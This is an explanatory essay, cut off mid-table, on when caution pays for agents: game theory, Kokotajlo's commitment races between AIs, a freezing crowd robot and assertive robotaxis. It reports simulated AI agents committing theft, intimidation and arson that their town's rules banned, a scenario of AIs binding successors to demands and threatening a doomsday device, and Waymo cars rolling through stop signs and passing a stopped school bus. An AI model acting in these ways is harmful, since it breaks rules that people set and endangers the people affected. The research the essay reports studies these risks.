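| Model | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Agents | 50 | 4 |
| Goal | Build a thriving civilization | Defeat the Ender Dragon |
| Duration | 3 hours | 27 hours 14 minutes |
| Deaths | 34 | 605 |
| Deaths per agent per hour | 0.23 | 5.6 |
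| Messages per agent per hour | 39 | 2.1 |

The goal may matter most. Defeating the dragon was a clear goal and the only criterion in the instructions, so the agents' own deaths didn't count against them. A "thriving civilization" has no definite endpoint, and an agent could reasonably take a growing list of dead citizens as evidence that the civilization isn't thriving. Some of what looks like excessive caution in Civ50 may therefore come from a sensible reading of a vague instruction.

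Team size matters too. Fifty agents would exhaust land that could support four, and they have 1,225 pairs of members to coordinate instead of 6. The difference in duration probably matters less, since the Gemini team had iron tools, diamonds and its first portal within two hours.

The Gemini agents also had help from an Easy world, which weakens monsters and prevents players from starving to death, and from general instructions to build reusable tools and record lessons. They were general-purpose coding agents, so experience with software can't be enough on its own to make agents cautious about dying in a game. There was only one dragon run, so it shows that a team can succeed while dying constantly, but not how often that would happen.

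### When doing nothing is fatal

In the points example, a careful agent could earn 1 point per step forever. But many agents have running costs, so the careful option may not be safe for them.

Suppose the points are energy, and the agent starts with 5, uses 1.5 on every step, and dies when it runs out. A careful step now loses 0.5 points overall, so an agent that takes only careful steps starves after 10 steps. A bold step gains 1.5 overall if it succeeds, and an agent that takes only bold steps lasts longer, 20 steps on average before a fatal failure. To live as long as possible, an agent should take one bold step in every four, which is just enough to replace the energy it uses and lets it last about 80 steps.

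*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulated a town with this kind of pressure. The agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking and voting, and their energy ran down unless they acted to earn more. They could pass laws with 70% approval. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the tools made them possible. Death was final, so a whole population could die out.

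The researchers ran five of these worlds in parallel for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same roles and starting conditions. Four worlds used a single model each and the fifth used a mixture. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account of the study, gives these results:

| World | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |
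| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Collapsed after about 4 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime still rising at the cutoff |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven of ten agents died |

The agents in the Claude and GPT-5-mini worlds were almost equally peaceful, yet all the Claude agents survived and all the GPT-5-mini agents died. Being peaceful evidently didn't keep an agent alive if it failed to earn energy. It is less clear that the GPT-5-mini agents were avoiding risk. Emergence AI reports only that they failed to take the actions needed for survival, which could equally be due to a lack of skill or attention.

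The crime rate doesn't explain the outcomes very well either. The Grok world averaged about 46 crimes a day before it collapsed, and the Gemini world averaged about the same over the full 15 days without collapsing. If the Grok agents died of recklessness, the kind of crimes they committed or some other risk they took must have mattered.

The Claude world succeeded, but its agents cast 98% of their votes in favour of the proposals before them, which Emergence AI itself compares to a rubber stamp. This did no visible harm in a peaceful town, but it might have if someone had made a dangerous proposal.

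All of this evidence comes from a company testing its own platform, and the company has an interest in showing that long simulations reveal things ordinary tests miss. It ran each configuration several times and found the same general pattern, but the figures come from one run it chose as representative. It says it isn't making causal claims about the models. The worlds received live news and had internet access, which makes the runs harder to repeat exactly.

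In the mixed world, Claude agents committed crimes, including theft and intimidation, though they had committed none in a world with only Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment, or how far it behaves as its designers intend, depends partly on the other agents around it. In the notation for the value of caution, O changed while the model and the rules stayed the same.

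Emergence AI suggests that the Claude agents may have learned bad norms from their neighbours in order to compete or survive. The points example offers a slightly different explanation. If others may end an agent's run whatever it does, its future is worth less, so it gains less from being cautious to protect that future. Simple imitation would produce the same behaviour, so we can't use the crime totals to distinguish between these explanations.

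Crimes in the mixed world levelled off at 352 when seven of the ten agents died. The company also suggests that mixing models may have restrained the disorder, but the deaths could explain the levelling off, because the three survivors had fewer agents to rob.

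## Standing firm, yielding and committing first

Sometimes the main danger to an agent is another agent that wants the same thing and may fight for it. The cautious policy is then to yield. How well yielding works depends on how many of the other agents are ready to fight and on what each side can see of the other's plans.

### How many fighters a population can support

Suppose agents meet in pairs over a prize worth W, and each has decided beforehand whether to fight or yield. A fighter takes the prize from a yielder. Two yielders settle the matter peacefully with an even chance each, so each expects W/2. Two fighters also have an even chance each, but the loser pays C for its injuries, so each expects (W − C)/2. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the row player expects:

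| | Other fights | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | −3 | 4 |
| Yield | 0 | 2 |

Biologists call this game hawk–dove. Its payoffs fall in the same order as in chicken, but each agent meets many others, so its average payoff depends on the share of them that fight. If that share is p, a fighter earns 4 − 7p on average and a yielder earns 2 − 2p. The value of caution is the yielder's average minus the fighter's, so V = 5p − 2, or (pC − W)/2 for any prize W and cost C.

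| Share of fighters | Fighter's average | Yielder's average | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.6 | −1 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.9 | 0.6 | +1.5 |
| 100% | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Yielding therefore does better relative to fighting as the share of fighters rises. If successful policies spread, through reproduction or imitation, the population settles where both policies do equally well, which is when the share of fighters is W/C, here 40%. If the gain from the prize exceeds the loss from an injury, V is negative at every share and everyone ends up fighting. Maynard Smith and Parker derive the same result in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), but they write V for the prize and D for the damage. Maynard Smith told Web of Stories that he invented the game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when people were already talking about hawks and doves.

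Making fights more harmful leaves everyone better off. If an injury lowers a fighter's payoff by 40 instead of 10, the stable share of fighters falls from 40% to 10%, fights fall from 16% of meetings to 1%, and the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.8. Making fights less harmful has the opposite effect, because it attracts more fighters.

Such a population would settle at 40%, but a given population may not be there. Companies choose how to train their language models, probably with little thought for such contests, so an agent would do better to estimate p from the rivals it meets.

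### Fighting back without striking first

An agent has options besides yielding to every attack and attacking everyone. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals with dangerous weapons seldom use them on their own species. In many snake species, for example, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. The usual explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price used a computer simulation to test whether it could also benefit the individual.

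In each contest, two animals took turns to use harmless tactics, use dangerous ones or retreat. A dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning was worth 60, a serious injury cost 100, and short contests earned a bonus of up to 20 for the time saved. Four of the five strategies were:

- the mouse, which never uses dangerous tactics and retreats at once from anyone who does;
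- the hawk, which always uses them;
- the bully, which attacks but backs off if the opponent keeps fighting back;
- the retaliator, which uses dangerous tactics only in reply to them.

After 2,000 contests of each type, the average payoffs to the strategy on the left were:

| | Against a mouse | Against a hawk | Against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
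| Bully | 80.0 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |

Against a hawk, instant retreat is best and fighting back is worst. But where almost everyone retaliates, a hawk loses 18.1 per contest, while retaliators gain 29 per contest with each other. Retaliators can therefore keep hawks from spreading, though any retaliator that meets a hawk is worse off for it. Mice do just as well as retaliators in such a population, so the number of mice can drift upward. Once mice exceed about 7% of the population, the fifth strategy, which occasionally attacks to see whether the opponent will fight back, does better than plain retaliation.

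Restraint also depended on how the fights worked. Maynard Smith and Price report that striking first would have the advantage if each dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing injury instead of 10%. The same would be true if retreating were as bad as being injured, as it would be for an animal that gets only one fight in its life. An animal with many chances ahead of it has more reason to be careful, much like the agent with many steps left to run. Maynard Smith and Parker report Gale and Eaves's finding that a mixture of hawks and bullies can also be stable, so a population's starting point may decide whether restraint takes hold.

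### Letting a visible difference decide

In most real contests, the two sides differ in some visible way, such as which animal found the territory first. Suppose every agent follows the rule of fighting if it was there first and yielding otherwise. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, each agent then earns 2 on average, because it wins half its contests and never fights. Among such agents, one that always fights earns 0.5 and one that always yields earns 1, so nobody gains by breaking the rule.

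The opposite rule, which favours the latecomer, works equally well in this example, as long as everyone uses the same rule. Maynard Smith and Parker find that fights return when the contestants have imperfect information about which role each of them holds. For AI agents that meet over a shared resource, an arbitrary convention that all of them can check may therefore be more useful than a well-judged level of toughness.

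### Removing one's own option to yield

An agent with no convention to rely on can try to create a difference between itself and its opponent by making itself unable to yield. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even a dollar more would cost him $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If $16,000 is still better for the seller than no sale, she has to accept it.

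The seller must know about the bet, and the bet must be hard to undo. If she can find the third party, she can offer them a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 if they refuse, which would leave them with nothing.

It also helps to look like someone who can't be reasoned with. Schelling's example is a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10, and who is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Elephants similarly keep away from a male in musth, a periodic state in which his glands secrete a dark fluid that runs down his face. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that this works because an elephant can't fake the fluid, whereas any animal can fake rage.

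In chicken, a driver can commit to going straight by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver. The other driver then gets 2 for swerving or 0 for crashing, so he swerves and the first driver gets 4. But if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. And if the other driver doesn't see the wheel go, he has no new reason to swerve, and the driver who threw it can no longer avoid him.

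Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. When a buyer and seller bargain face to face, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. When they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then no sale is possible even though both wanted one. A side known to be unreachable has an advantage in bargaining by letter, because no message can deter it from committing.

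Deciding whether to commit first is itself a game of chicken, because both drivers may commit at once. Let r be the chance that the other driver throws out the wheel without looking, and suppose that two drivers who keep their wheels agree to swerve, which gives them 3 each. Throwing out the wheel then has an expected payoff of 4(1 − r), and keeping it and watching has one of 3(1 − r) + 2r. The value of caution is the difference, V = 3r − 1, so watching is better once r exceeds 1/3. If a crash has a payoff of −100 instead of 0, watching is better once r exceeds about 1%.

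### The commitment race

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, applies this reasoning to advanced AI agents that can change their own code. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. In some conflicts, an agent that binds itself before its rival does gets a better deal.
2. An agent that always picks the action with the best expected consequences will yield to a rival it knows to be bound, since yielding beats fighting.
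3. A rival that expects this can exploit it by committing to a high demand without looking at the agent's plans first.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns about the other, and so before it has thought enough.
5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible demands, and the result may be disastrous if they can't back out.

"Before" here refers to what each agent knows when it settles its plans, not to clock time. An agent that predicts its rival's demand is in the same position as one that has received it. As with the inventor who tested her design, learning more hurts the agent because the other side expects it to act on what it learns.

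Even agents that only want a fair deal can fail to agree. Kokotajlo describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying, because they use different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain. Suppose two agents share 100 hours of computer time, and the second can use at most 50 of them. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have used, which comes to about 67 hours for the first and 33 for the second. If the first agent has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 hours in total, even though each demand is fair by that agent's own definition.

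Kokotajlo suspects that AIs may be more prone to such traps than people are, because an AI could bind itself just by altering its code, and concern for its reputation might not restrain it enough. He says he holds his claims weakly, and he doesn't predict that disaster is the default outcome.

I think the step from exploitation to haste needs the most care, because it depends on how likely the rival is to commit blindly.

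If a clash would be catastrophic, even a 1% chance of one makes it better for an agent to study its rivals before committing. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh the benefits of thinking longer, and claims only that they will commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. But an agent that avoids studying its rivals will estimate the chance of a clash poorly.

### Refusing to reward the commitment

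Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argues that a sensible agent doesn't have to yield to a rival that has committed to a demand. Suppose two agents can split $10 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. The first considers an even split fair, and the second has committed to demanding $6. Yudkowsky would have the first agent accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand earns the second just under $5 on average, less than it would have got by asking for an even split. Against a demand for $9, the first agent would accept slightly less than 5/9 of the time. If enough agents behave like this, committing first to a high demand no longer gives an agent an advantage.

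DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, answers that this policy doesn't settle bargaining. The policy deters only rivals that know about it before they choose their demands. A rival can also use the same reasoning to bind itself to a high demand, expecting the fair-minded agent to see this and adjust. Different AIs also may not arrive at the same idea of fairness, or even the same way of making decisions.

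In the example of two agents sharing computer time, the first demands 67 hours and the second thinks 50 would be fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the second agent accepts about three-quarters of the time, so an honest disagreement prevents a deal about a quarter of the time. That is much better than certain conflict, but it's still a considerable loss for two agents that both meant to be fair. DiGiovanni does expect smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to treating this argument as proof that they will.

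Another reply is that agents needn't hurry. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it doesn't examine its rival's commitment until it has made its own. If the two agents' claims then overlap slightly, mild punishments can limit the damage. In the post's example, two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each cuts the other's share to 49%, and then by a further half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so together they lose 6% of the pie.

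The writer soon found a possibly fatal flaw in the punishment scheme. An agent might sensibly exempt rivals that committed without knowing about the exemption, since refusing them would deter nobody. But then an agent can win by committing in ignorance, and the race to commit first may begin again. The scheme might still keep small overlaps from growing into large ones. Language models may also find it difficult to stay ignorant of rivals, because their training data can include descriptions of how other models behave.

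### Commitments with conditions

Kokotajlo's last step assumes that each agent commits without taking the other's commitment into account. If each can verify the other's program, they could instead make commitments that depend on each other's. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent could commit to cooperating only if the other has made the same commitment. With the payoffs used earlier, two such agents get 3 each instead of 2, and an agent that always defects gains nothing by playing against one of them.

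Dividing a resource is harder. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource and see what the other has done only afterwards. Each could have added a clause withdrawing its demand if the other's was incompatible. But a rival that saw such a clause could exploit it by demanding more, so both have a reason to leave it out.

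To see how much the clause helps, suppose that two agents split the resource evenly when both have the clause. When only one has it, that agent accepts 40, and when neither has it, both get nothing.

| | Other has the clause | Other has no clause |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| No clause | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is another hawk–dove game. If c is the share of agents with the clause, including it adds V = 40 − 50c to an agent's payoff, so an agent does better to include it as long as fewer than 80% of the others do. In the stable mixture, 20% leave it out, everyone averages 48, and 4% of meetings end with nothing for either side. Conditions therefore remove most of the clashes in this example but leave some agents a reason to be stubborn. DiGiovanni argues more generally that conditional commitments let an agent allow for contingencies but don't remove its incentive to limit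 how far its choices depend on the other agent's.

### A delay before commitments bind

The proposed Boomerang protocol aims to make the order of commitments visible before any of them become binding. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker can withdraw it until then. Each agent submits its final decision in sealed form. The agent that registered later may make its decision depend on the earlier agent's, but not the other way round.

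Suppose Alice and Bob are playing chicken with a one-minute delay. Each driver loses 100 in a crash, gains 10 by going straight when the other swerves, and loses 20 by swerving. Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob does the same without having seen her commitment. Ordinarily they would crash, but the protocol lets Bob submit the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine". Alice keeps hers, so Bob swerves and loses 20, while Alice gains 10.

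An additional rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob. He might propose that they both stop, and that he publicly concede and pay her 1. She would then get 11 and he would lose only 1.

Under the protocol, a hasty commitment doesn't have to be final. The protocol also gives the agents a visible difference to settle the contest, much as arriving first does for animals. The agents still race to register, because the first gets the better position, but they can think calmly afterwards. Bob could still go straight to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Getting everyone to use the system would probably be harder, since an agent that can bind itself elsewhere without a delay can still make a hasty, final commitment.

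### Making a clash less costly

Safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022, are meant to limit the damage when agents make incompatible commitments. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. The agents don't have to agree on a fair split, because they can keep their original demands and change only what happens if those demands clash.

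*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni and colleagues, describes one way to do this. Each agent submits a program with a default plan and a rule for improving on the result. If both programs allow renegotiation and their rules pick the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its default plan. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands 50% and another demands 80%, and by default the second triggers a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both make the same demands and still fight for control, but the second does not trigger the device.

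An agent can instead adopt a "surrogate goal" by arranging to care about something harmless, so that a rival can threaten that rather than something valuable. If the agent is just as likely to give in to the new threat, the rival loses no bargaining power, and carrying out the threat does less harm.

Agents may also be more stubborn if a clash does them less harm. Suppose in the 60% example two agents without the withdrawal clause now get 30 each instead of nothing.

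| | Share without the clause | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A clash leaves 0 each | 20% | 48 |
| A clash leaves 30 each, commitments unchanged | 20% | 49.2 |
| A clash leaves 30 each, commitments adjust | 50% | 45 |

The improvement works as intended if commitments stay the same. But stubborn agents now earn 54 on average and the others only 48, so more agents become stubborn until everyone is worse off than before. The same happens in hawk–dove when injuries become less severe. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger and expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. How they could verify that is still an open question. The agents also have to settle on the same improvement, although DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each would choose to take part.

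A surrogate goal arguably works only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments, so an agent that waits too long could lose the chance. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, after which a war wipes out humanity and nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center has found informally that current models mostly reason poorly about these agreements, and it plans to test for specific mistakes that would rule them out. It is wary of training models to bargain more cautiously in general, because they might then put off commitments that would make a later conflict less destructive.

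## Robots and cars that give way to people

The agents described so far mostly risked points, prizes or their own survival. A robot in a crowd or a car at a crossing can injure people who never agreed to take that risk, so engineers usually make it yield when in doubt. But a machine that yields too readily may never reach its destination, and people can learn to take advantage of it.

### How a careful robot gets stuck

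Suppose a robot has to cross a busy hall without hitting anyone. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, describe how planning software can conclude that every way forward is unsafe, even when there is a way through. They call this the "freezing robot" problem. With illustrative numbers, it arises as follows:

1. The planner forecasts each person's path separately, for example by assuming that everyone keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction.
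2. The forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look. If the standard deviation of a person's sideways position grows by 0.4 metres per second, the planner needs a strip about 1.6 metres wide to be 95% sure of containing that person one second from now, and about 8 metres wide for five seconds from now.
3. The planner combines the risks along each path the robot could take. If a path passes six people and has a 2% chance of hitting each of them, the total risk is about 11%.
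4. If the permitted risk is 10%, the planner rejects that path. In a dense enough crowd it rejects all of them, and the robot stops or makes a long detour.

Each person in this example adds only a small risk. With five people along the path, the total risk would be 9.6%, which is low enough for the robot to go.

### Why better forecasts are not enough

Predicting people's movements more accurately helps in a sparse crowd, because narrower forecasts leave more free space between the predicted paths. But *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that even perfect forecasts fail in a dense one.

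Suppose four people are walking side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. Each person is half a metre wide, so they leave 1 metre free, split into five gaps of 20 centimetres. The robot is also half a metre wide, so a planner with a perfect prediction of where all four will walk would find no gap it fits through. Yet if the two people on each side moved 15 centimetres towards the nearer wall, the middle gap would be just wide enough.

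Trautman argues that a robot that knows everyone's path perfectly can plan at least as well as one with uncertain forecasts. But as more people fill the same floor, even the best plan around their fixed paths becomes longer or riskier, without limit. Better forecasts can only bring a planner closer to that best plan, which may be to stay put.

The underlying mistake is to plan as if people will follow the same paths whatever the robot does. In the notation for the value of caution, the planner treats O as a list of movements, but O is a set of policies that respond to the robot.

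### Expecting people to make room

To correct the mistake, Trautman models the robot as one more member of the crowd, in which everyone gives way a little. He rejects the alternative of assuming that everybody will get out of the robot's way, because that would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

His planner samples many possible paths for the robot and the people near it, then gives each combination of paths a weight. For every pair, at every moment, it multiplies the weight by

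1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. If α is 0.99, two bodies in the same place multiply the weight by 0.01, two at distance h multiply it by 0.40, and two at distance 3h hardly change it. Combinations with a collision therefore become very unlikely, while those in which people step aside and the robot passes between them remain plausible.

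The robot takes the first step of its path in the most probable combination. The planner then repeats the calculation with new observations, about ten times a second. If someone keeps coming straight at the robot, the observations gradually outweigh the expectation that they will make room, and the robot goes around them.

Trautman first tested the cooperative planner on video of pedestrians outside a university building. In ten runs, a planner that assumed no cooperation took paths about 9% longer on average. The pedestrians in the video had already made room for a real person walking the same route, so the test showed that the cooperative planner could predict such an opening, but not that people would make one for a robot.

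### 488 trips across a cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested a robot in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to cross 6 metres of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. The researchers made it about as bulky as a human torso, because diners had barely noticed an earlier, slimmer version.

The researchers recorded 488 runs over about three months. They counted a run as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

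| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues report that the best cooperative planner was more than three times as safe as the noncooperative one. But the noncooperative planner also faced dense crowds more often. The last column corrects for this by applying each planner's failure rate at each density to the crowds that the noncooperative planner met. After this correction, the cooperative planner is still about twice as safe.

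The middle row is the best evidence that the problem isn't only prediction. That planner predicted where people were heading more crudely than the noncooperative planner did, yet it was safer because its model assumed they would make room.

The noncooperative planner's caution even made it more dangerous. It found few openings in the crowd, so the robot often crept along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid a collision.

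The researchers also tested a simple "reactive" planner, which drove straight ahead at the highest speed that kept the risk of collision low. It was always safe, but it slowed sharply as the crowd grew and stopped moving forward above about 0.55 people per square metre. At most densities, the best cooperative planner was nearly as fast as people steering the robot by remote control.

Trautman was the safety operator in every run and presumably knew which planner was in use, which could have affected when he pressed stop. There were also few runs in the densest crowds. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, the best planner had five runs, all unsafe, so expecting people to cooperate also has limits.

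Learning from experience doesn't automatically solve the problem either. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel simulated two planners that had learned to navigate by trial and error. One froze, and the other kept moving but collided too often to be usable.

Another approach is to make the robot cautious earlier, while it can still take another route. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) predict where the robot would get stuck among pedestrians or get in their way, and steer it around that zone. They report more than 80% less freezing in difficult settings.

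Stopping can also change how people treat a robot. Trautman told Caltech that passersby generally ignored a robot that moved with purpose but began to harass one that paused, sometimes trying to corner it. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that pausing can make a crowd harder to cross.

### What pedestrians learn from a car that always stops

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study a similar problem at street crossings. A pedestrian and a driver are playing chicken because each wants the other to wait. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers, who might not stop. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop, they can step out whenever they like.

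To see how this works, suppose that stepping out at once saves a pedestrian time worth 1 and that being hit costs 1,000. If k is the chance that the car fails to stop, the value of caution for the pedestrian is

V = 1,000k − (1 − k) = 1,001k − 1.

V is zero when k is about 0.1%. If human drivers fail to stop 1% of the time, V is +9 and the pedestrian waits. If an automated car fails once in 100,000 times, V is −0.99 and the pedestrian steps out. Being hit is much worse than the value used here, so a car would have to be more reliable before anyone stepped out in front of it, but the same reasoning applies.

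The pedestrian's response can also cancel some of the safety gain. In this example nobody steps out in front of human drivers, so nobody is hit. If 1,000 people a day step out in front of automated cars, one is hit about every 100 days, even though the cars are a thousand times as reliable as human drivers. Real pedestrians don't all follow the same rule, and some already step out in front of human drivers, so automated cars could raise or lower the number of people hit. But a safety estimate that assumes pedestrians will behave as they do now may be too optimistic.

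The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that Millard-Ball's analysis depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are automated. If they can't, they have to judge the risk by the average car. With the numbers above, stepping out would then be worth the risk only once about 90% of cars were automated. A robotaxi with conspicuous sensors on its roof loses this protection because people can recognise it from a distance.

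According to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked, Millard-Ball thinks cars that give way to pedestrians could encourage more pedestrian-oriented neighbourhoods, though their slowness in city traffic might also put off buyers. Whether the cars yield too much depends on how passengers' time is weighed against pedestrians' time. Always yielding rewards those who push ahead, just as fighting is most successful among yielders in the hawk–dove game.

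### Making it costly to push in

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether people exploit a car that always yields, and whether the car can discourage them. Participants played an online game in which a human-controlled car and an automated one approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way.

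Each person played 20 rounds and had the right of way in half of them. A round paid 13 cents, minus 1 cent for every two seconds the person took to get across. In the control group, the automated car backed off the bridge whenever the person "bullied" it, the researchers' term for driving onto the bridge out of turn.

In the other group, the automated car behaved the same way at first but punished each act of bullying in the next round. It drove onto the bridge and blocked the person for about 18 seconds before crossing, which limited that person's pay to about 2 cents. It also sounded its horn while someone was bullying it and throughout the punishment round.

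The punishment's name comes from the Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses a policy and a follower picks the best response to it. The researchers set a cap on the person's payoff and computed the automated car's best policy under that cap. With no cap, the car's best policy was to bully the person by always crossing first. The harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge forever. The 2-cent cap produced a punishment between these extremes, without any threat of a crash.

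In the simplified game the researchers used for their calculations, the person earned 12 cents for crossing first and 10 for crossing second. A person who bullied therefore gained about 2 cents in one round and lost 8 to 10 in the next.

| | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 37 |
| Bullied at least once | 16 | 31 |
| Bullied only once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied again | 16 | 17 |

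Everyone in the control group who bullied the car did so more than once. One of them called the car "completely submissive". In the group that faced punishment, nearly half of the bullies stopped after the first time, and most of the rest stopped after a few rounds. People also knew when they were being unfair. Only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the other group.

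This is good evidence that people take advantage of a car that always yields when they can earn money by doing so and nobody can get hurt, but weaker evidence that punishment would work on a road. The researchers didn't test the horn separately, so it may account for part of the effect, although in their comments participants mostly credited the car's change of behaviour.

On a real street, a pedestrian who steps out may never meet the same car again, so the car may have no later chance to respond. A company could track offenders across its fleet, but that would mean identifying people in public. Blocking a real bridge for 18 seconds would also delay people behind the two cars who had done nothing wrong.

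### Robotaxis tuned to be more assertive

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has made its cars yield less readily. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, who says the company has been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He says this is necessary to expand in San Francisco, where the streets get busy, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

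Passengers and pedestrians noticed the change. One man told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. According to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), the cars now hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly. It also lists illegal U-turns and rolling stops, in which a car slows at a stop sign without fully stopping. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) mentions abrupt lane changes.

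These reports mix several kinds of behaviour. A car that sets off promptly once a pedestrian is clear is decisive and can help others by making its intentions obvious, whereas one that rolls through a stop sign gives up a safety margin that the law requires. Ludwick's argument about disruption supports setting off promptly much better than it supports rolling through stop signs.

A more assertive driving style is hard to judge mainly because the people who benefit from it aren't always the people it puts at risk. Suppose it saves 10 seconds per junction but adds a one-in-ten-million chance of seriously injuring someone. Over ten million junctions, it would save about 28,000 hours and cause one serious injury on average. The passengers save most of the time, while the injured person may be a pedestrian who gained nothing. Unless the car's operator has to pay for the harm, caution can therefore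 leave the operator worse off even when it benefits the whole group of people affected.

Both sides of this trade-off are measurable in principle. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* also reports a 96% reduction in injury-causing crashes at intersections. Both reductions are large, but we can't tell from them whether assertive driving helped. Finding out would require comparing the same cars on similar streets before and after they began driving more assertively, and counting near misses and delays to other road users as well as crashes.

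In some situations, such as when a school bus has stopped, a car should wait however much traffic it holds up. A child crossing in front of the bus may be hidden from view, and can't be expected to make room as an adult in a cafeteria would. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and Waymo issued a software recall over such incidents that December. The recall isn't evidence that the assertive tuning was to blame, since a car could also make this mistake because it failed to recognise the bus's signals.

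## Seeking cooperation when agents meet again

Agents that trade, bid or share equipment often meet the same partners many times, so each can base its next move on the partner's last one. This can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns more in a single round.

### How likely the next meeting has to be

Most experiments on the repeated dilemma use the same payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Let w be the chance that another round follows the current one, and suppose the partner cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects for good. The value of cooperating rather than defecting from the start works out as follows:

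1. The match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − w).
2. Defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w).
3. The difference is V = (4w − 2)/(1 − w), which is zero when w = 0.5.

The threshold of 0.5 is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1). The numerator is what the agent gains by defecting once, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls when the partner starts to punish it.

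| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | V |
|---|---|---|
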